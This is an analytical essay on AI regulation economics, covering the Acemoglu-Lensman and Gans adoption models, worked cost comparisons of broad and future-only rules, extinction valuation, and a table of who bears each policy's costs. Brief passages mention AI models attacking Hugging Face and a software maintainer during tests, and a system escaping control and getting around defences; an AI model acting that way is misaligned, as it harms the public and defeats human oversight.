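Compliance costs are fairly certain, but nobody knows whether a catastrophe is coming. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a risky technology while still learning about the danger. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

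Society learns only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however many sectors have switched. A planner who cares about the average outcome should let a sector switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *h*)].

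*O* and *N* are a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at the rates *g* and *h*. The planner puts the probability that a disaster is coming at *μ*. If one is coming, it arrives at the rate *λ* a year, and there is a probability *η* that a sector using the new technology gets stuck with that technology. The damage is *δ* times the new technology's output, and the planner discounts the future at the rate *ρ*.

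Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. In the first year, a sector that switches has about a 0.5% chance of being stuck in a disaster. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, even the least harmful sector would then lose the equivalent of 50 years of output. The expected loss is 25% of a year's output, and the new technology starts with no advantage to offset it, so every sector should wait.

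After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, the condition implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that the last should switch after about 40. If it grows at 3.8%, the first should switch after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but it also makes the damage grow faster in any sector that gets stuck with it, and for the most harmful sectors this second effect is larger.

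These dates depend heavily on the discount rate. If the same condition uses 5% instead of 4%, the last sectors switch sooner, after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the faster technology would no longer finish later. The starting probability is also a rough choice. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the 10% median from a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. They advise caution about their conclusions and note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. They also leave out rival countries, which might adopt the technology while others wait.

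The model gives little reason to exempt AI software just because it already exists. The planner sorts uses by how much damage they could do and how hard they'd be to reverse, not by how old the software is. Early adoption can itself be a problem, because a sector that comes to depend on a fairly harmless version may be unable to stop using the software when a more dangerous version replaces it.

The paper's policy advice would allow much of today's AI. It would tax each use, with the highest rates where adoption is hardest to reverse and where companies would bear little of the damage they cause. If governments can't set a separate tax for every sector, they can let low-damage sectors decide when to adopt AI and make the others wait. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation if companies bear only part of the damage. A regulator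 would have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, which is easier for power grids than for a chatbot used in many sectors.

### When use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that society learns about harm only by using the technology and learns nothing by waiting. The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The more widely people use the technology in the first period, the more likely a regulator is to discover any harm before the second.

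Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, the planner should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below a third. At 40%, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it's safe, which has a 60% chance, the second period is worth 0.9, so learning this adds 0.54. The total is 0.34, so the planner should adopt the technology despite expecting a loss at first. In this example, learning raises the limit from a 33% chance of harm to about 49%.

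That result assumes that the regulator can withdraw the technology. If adoption is permanent, a planner who sees a 30% chance of harm should start with about 59% of full adoption, whereas one who could withdraw the technology should start with full adoption. If adoption is permanent and the chance of harm is 35%, the planner should start with about 46%, to learn something while limiting the risk, and at 40% it's best not to start.

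Gans's model supports leaving products unrestricted if a regulator can withdraw them and somebody is watching for harm. A chatbot on a company's own servers meets these conditions fairly well, but a published open-weight model doesn't. In an article for Project Syndicate, Gans recommends experimenting with AI on a small scale while people can still limit the damage, and looking for ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

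How people learn about a danger therefore matters as much as how large it is. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the laboratory resembles the real setting, and badly when the harm depends on how people respond. Past cases fit this distinction. Families and regulators learned about the alleged harms of companion chatbots after real teenagers used them. The attacks on Hugging Face and the software maintainer happened during tests, before most customers could discover the same behaviour. A government can often learn about the risks of weapons and loss of control without a model being sold to millions of people, so Gans's case for faster adoption is weaker for those risks.

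The case for learning from a technology's use is weaker still if the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe. Gans writes mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a society can survive and respond to. In his model, a harmful technology does damage *d* in the first period, and the planner then continues with better information. It isn't sensible to find out in this way whether an AI model can start a pandemic.

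*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that a legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can cheaply do most of the compliance work, such as running tests and writing reports. This would reduce the burden on small companies. But a dangerous model might arrive before AI can do this work cheaply, and better tools would not shorten a compulsory waiting period. A developer's AI would also be helping to certify that developer's own AI, so somebody would have to check its work.

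### A worked comparison

A policymaker can compare a broad rule, which covers current and future AI, with a future-only rule by putting a dollar value on the risk that each removes. In an example with invented figures, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The broad rule costs $50 billion and lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. The future-only rule costs $5 billion and lowers it by 1 point.

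The broad rule reduces expected loss by $120 billion, and the future-only rule reduces it by $100 billion. The future-only rule is the better choice because the broad rule costs $45 billion more but reduces expected loss by only another $20 billion.

Now suppose the future-only rule misses 40% of the dangerous systems, because some are already on sale and others fall below its threshold. If every dangerous system carries the same risk, the rule lowers the probability by only 0.6 points. The broad rule's advantage grows to 0.6 points, which is worth $60 billion and justifies the extra $45 billion. In general, the broad rule is worth its extra cost when

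*L* × [*B* − (1 − *m*)*F*] > *C*,

where *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, *B* and *F* are the reductions in probability from the broad and future-only rules, *m* is the share of dangerous systems that the future-only rule misses, and *C* is the broad rule's extra cost. With these figures, the choice changes at a miss rate of 25%. Changing one figure at a time moves that point a long way.

| Change to the example | Miss rate above which the broad rule is better |
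|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The broad rule costs $30 billion | 5% |
| The broad rule costs $100 billion | 75% |
| The catastrophe costs $5 trillion | 70% |
| The catastrophe costs $25 trillion | Better even if nothing is missed |
| The broad rule also prevents $30 billion of present harm | Better even if nothing is missed |
| The broad rule slows defenders, so it cuts the risk by only 1.1 points | 35% |

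Of these figures, the estimate of the broad rule's cost is the easiest to improve with evidence. The official estimates are mostly in the hundreds of millions a year, even for rules that cover thousands of companies, so a $50 billion cost would have to come mainly from lost or delayed products. A broad disclosure law might cost far less. If it cost only $1 billion more than the future-only rule, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 points more to be worth it.

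The miss rate is much harder to estimate because nobody has a list of dangerous systems to check a rule against, and the result of the example depends heavily on it. The rate may not be close to zero, since efficient models can stay below a compute threshold and existing models can become more capable through new tools. But a policymaker who believes that only superintelligence could cause a $10 trillion loss can reasonably assume that a future-only rule would miss very little.

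Suppose a third rule covers every frontier model, old and new, but no other software. It costs $10 billion and lowers the probability by 1 point. The extra $5 billion over the future-only rule is worth paying if the future-only rule misses more than 5% of dangerous systems. Much of a broad rule's cost comes from covering ordinary software, which a legislature can exempt while still covering the most capable products on the market.

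### When the catastrophe is extinction

This arithmetic works less well for extinction, because there is no agreed price for it. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million. Extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, before counting anyone not yet born. The broad rule would be worth its extra $45 billion if it lowered the probability of extinction by about six in a million more than the future-only rule did, but nobody can estimate the effect of an AI law that precisely.

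Opponents can use the same reasoning against the rule. If a broad rule let a less careful country take the lead in AI and so raised the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $80 billion, more than the cost of the rule itself. Supporters and opponents can each reach the answer they want by adjusting a probability too small for anyone to measure. Including future generations makes this problem worse because it raises the stakes.

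Economists also disagree about how much risk is worth taking for greater wealth. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average. They cite Charles Jones (2023), who considers an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Whether to use that AI depends largely on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Even a small chance of extinction isn't worth taking if a comfortable person gains little from becoming ten times richer, but a larger gamble can look acceptable if well-being keeps rising with income.

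Someone who rejects the whole calculation could set a maximum acceptable risk and look for the cheapest rule that keeps the risk below it. They would avoid putting a monetary value on humanity's survival, but they would still have to estimate how much each rule lowers the risk. This approach can also justify enormous spending if no cheap rule meets the limit. Expected costs are therefore most useful for comparing rules aimed at large but survivable disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across a country. For extinction, calculating expected costs can show which assumptions lead to a conclusion, but not whether to accept it.

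### Who pays under each policy

The company with the legal duty doesn't always bear the cost. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have bound computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Developers can pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices.

Other proposals shift costs to the public. Ball's private governance plan would let frontier developers volunteer for oversight by government-licensed private bodies. In return, they would gain immunity from lawsuits by people harmed when customers misuse their models. Developers would avoid a compulsory regulator, but some victims might have nobody to collect damages from.

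The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found a less obvious drawback in the federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Congress could override state laws at once, but the tests, definitions and outside assessors meant to replace them could take years to put in place. During that time, the public would face a risk that the state laws had reduced. The government agency would also need enough staff to finish the plan's compulsory evaluations on time.

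| Policy | What it spares | What it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by frontier developers, as in SB 53 | Small developers, narrow software and all permitted uses | A developer that reports a danger and releases the model anyway | Large developers |
| Compulsory testing without a power to block, as OpenAI proposed in June 2026 | Every product the developer still wants to release | A model released despite a bad result, or before the tests finish | Large developers and taxpayers |
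| Compulsory testing with a power to block, as Anthropic proposed in June 2026 | Small developers and models below the threshold | Efficient models below the threshold | Large developers, taxpayers and customers who have to wait |
| A future-only rule | All current products | Dangerous models already in use, and upgrades that the rule does not count as new | Developers of new models, and people harmed by existing ones |
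| A ban on superintelligence and its precursor traits | Narrow software, if the list of traits is precise | Dangerous abilities that are not on the list | Developers, and users of any coding agents that it covers |
| A limit on training compute, as in the MIRI treaty | Models that developers have already trained | Misuse of downloaded models | Everyone who would have benefited from better models |
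| Rules on high-risk uses, as in the EU AI Act | Most everyday uses | Accidents inside a laboratory | Companies that make or use hiring, credit and similar software |
| Voluntary private oversight, as Ball proposed in 2025 | Developers that do not volunteer | Those same developers | Participating developers, and victims who can no longer sue them |
| Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Any product, until it causes harm | A catastrophe too large for the company to pay for | Developers and their insurers |
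| Research, DNA screening and software repair | All AI software | A system that escapes control and gets around the defences | Taxpayers, DNA suppliers and software maintainers |
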